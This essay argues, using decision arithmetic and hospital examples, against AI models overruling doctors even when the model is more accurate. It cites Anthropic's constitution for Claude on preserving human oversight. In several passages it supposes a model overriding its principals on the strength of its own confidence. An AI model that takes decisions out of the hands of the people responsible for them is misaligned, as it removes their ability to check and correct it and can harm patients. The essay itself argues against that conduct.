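Being right about a decision doesn't give someone the authority to make it. A patient consents to treatment by a particular doctor, and the hospital makes that doctor responsible for it. The doctor can be questioned or sued about it afterwards. In many countries, a pharmacist who is sure that a prescription is wrong may refuse to fill it and call the doctor, but may not write a different one. Even a doctor who knows which treatment is best has no right to give it to a competent adult who refuses.

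Reversibility also matters. Suppose overruling a wrong decision gains one point and overruling a right one loses k points. Acting then raises the expected score only when q is above k ÷ (1 + k), so a model with q = 0.69 should act only if k is below about 2.25. Delaying a routine drug by an hour might meet that condition, but canceling an urgent operation almost certainly wouldn't. Irreversible mistakes are worse when copies of one model work in many hospitals, because they may all make the same mistake before anyone notices the first.

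The last premise is that others can check the model's claim to know better. A model that is right and a model that is wrongly confident will make the same claim, so a hospital that lets a model overrule doctors whenever the model is confident gives that power to both. Graded results on similar cases would let the hospital tell them apart, and so would reasons that another doctor can verify before anyone acts.

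Anthropic addressed part of this question in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave and which Anthropic uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behavior during the current period of AI development, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. Claude doesn't have to agree with its overseers, and it can voice objections and decline to take part in something it considers wrong.

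The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that Anthropic's reason for the rule is that current models can cause harm through flawed beliefs, gaps in their values or a limited grasp of context. Flawed beliefs threaten premise 2, and limited context threatens premise 3. The rule concerns oversight of Claude, not every decision by a doctor or lawyer, so it applies to ordinary professional disagreements only by analogy. It also describes what Anthropic wants and is not evidence of how Claude behaves.

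A model that may not overrule an expert can still tell her that it disagrees and why. In the example with p = 0.9 and h = 0.8, the expert alone gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the model alone gets 90. Suppose the model explains each disagreement and the expert decides. If she accepts two-thirds of the right corrections and a quarter of the wrong ones, she gains 12 answers and loses 2, which also gives 90. If the model's true reliability is only 0.75, the model alone gets 75 right, while the expert, accepting corrections at the same rates, gets 80 + 10 − 5 = 85. These acceptance rates are invented, and an expert who accepted every correction would get only 75 in the second case.

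An expert who ignored every correction would get nothing from the model, and her errors would harm patients. This is the best argument for letting a more reliable model overrule her. But a hospital that has seen the graded record can give the model the final say on a particular type of case and let doctors appeal. The people responsible for the decision would then have handed it over based on evidence they could check, rather than having the model take it from them. This process is too slow for an emergency nobody has planned for, so a hospital that wants a model to act in emergencies has to decide in advance which reversible steps the model may take, such as pausing an infusion while it calls a doctor.
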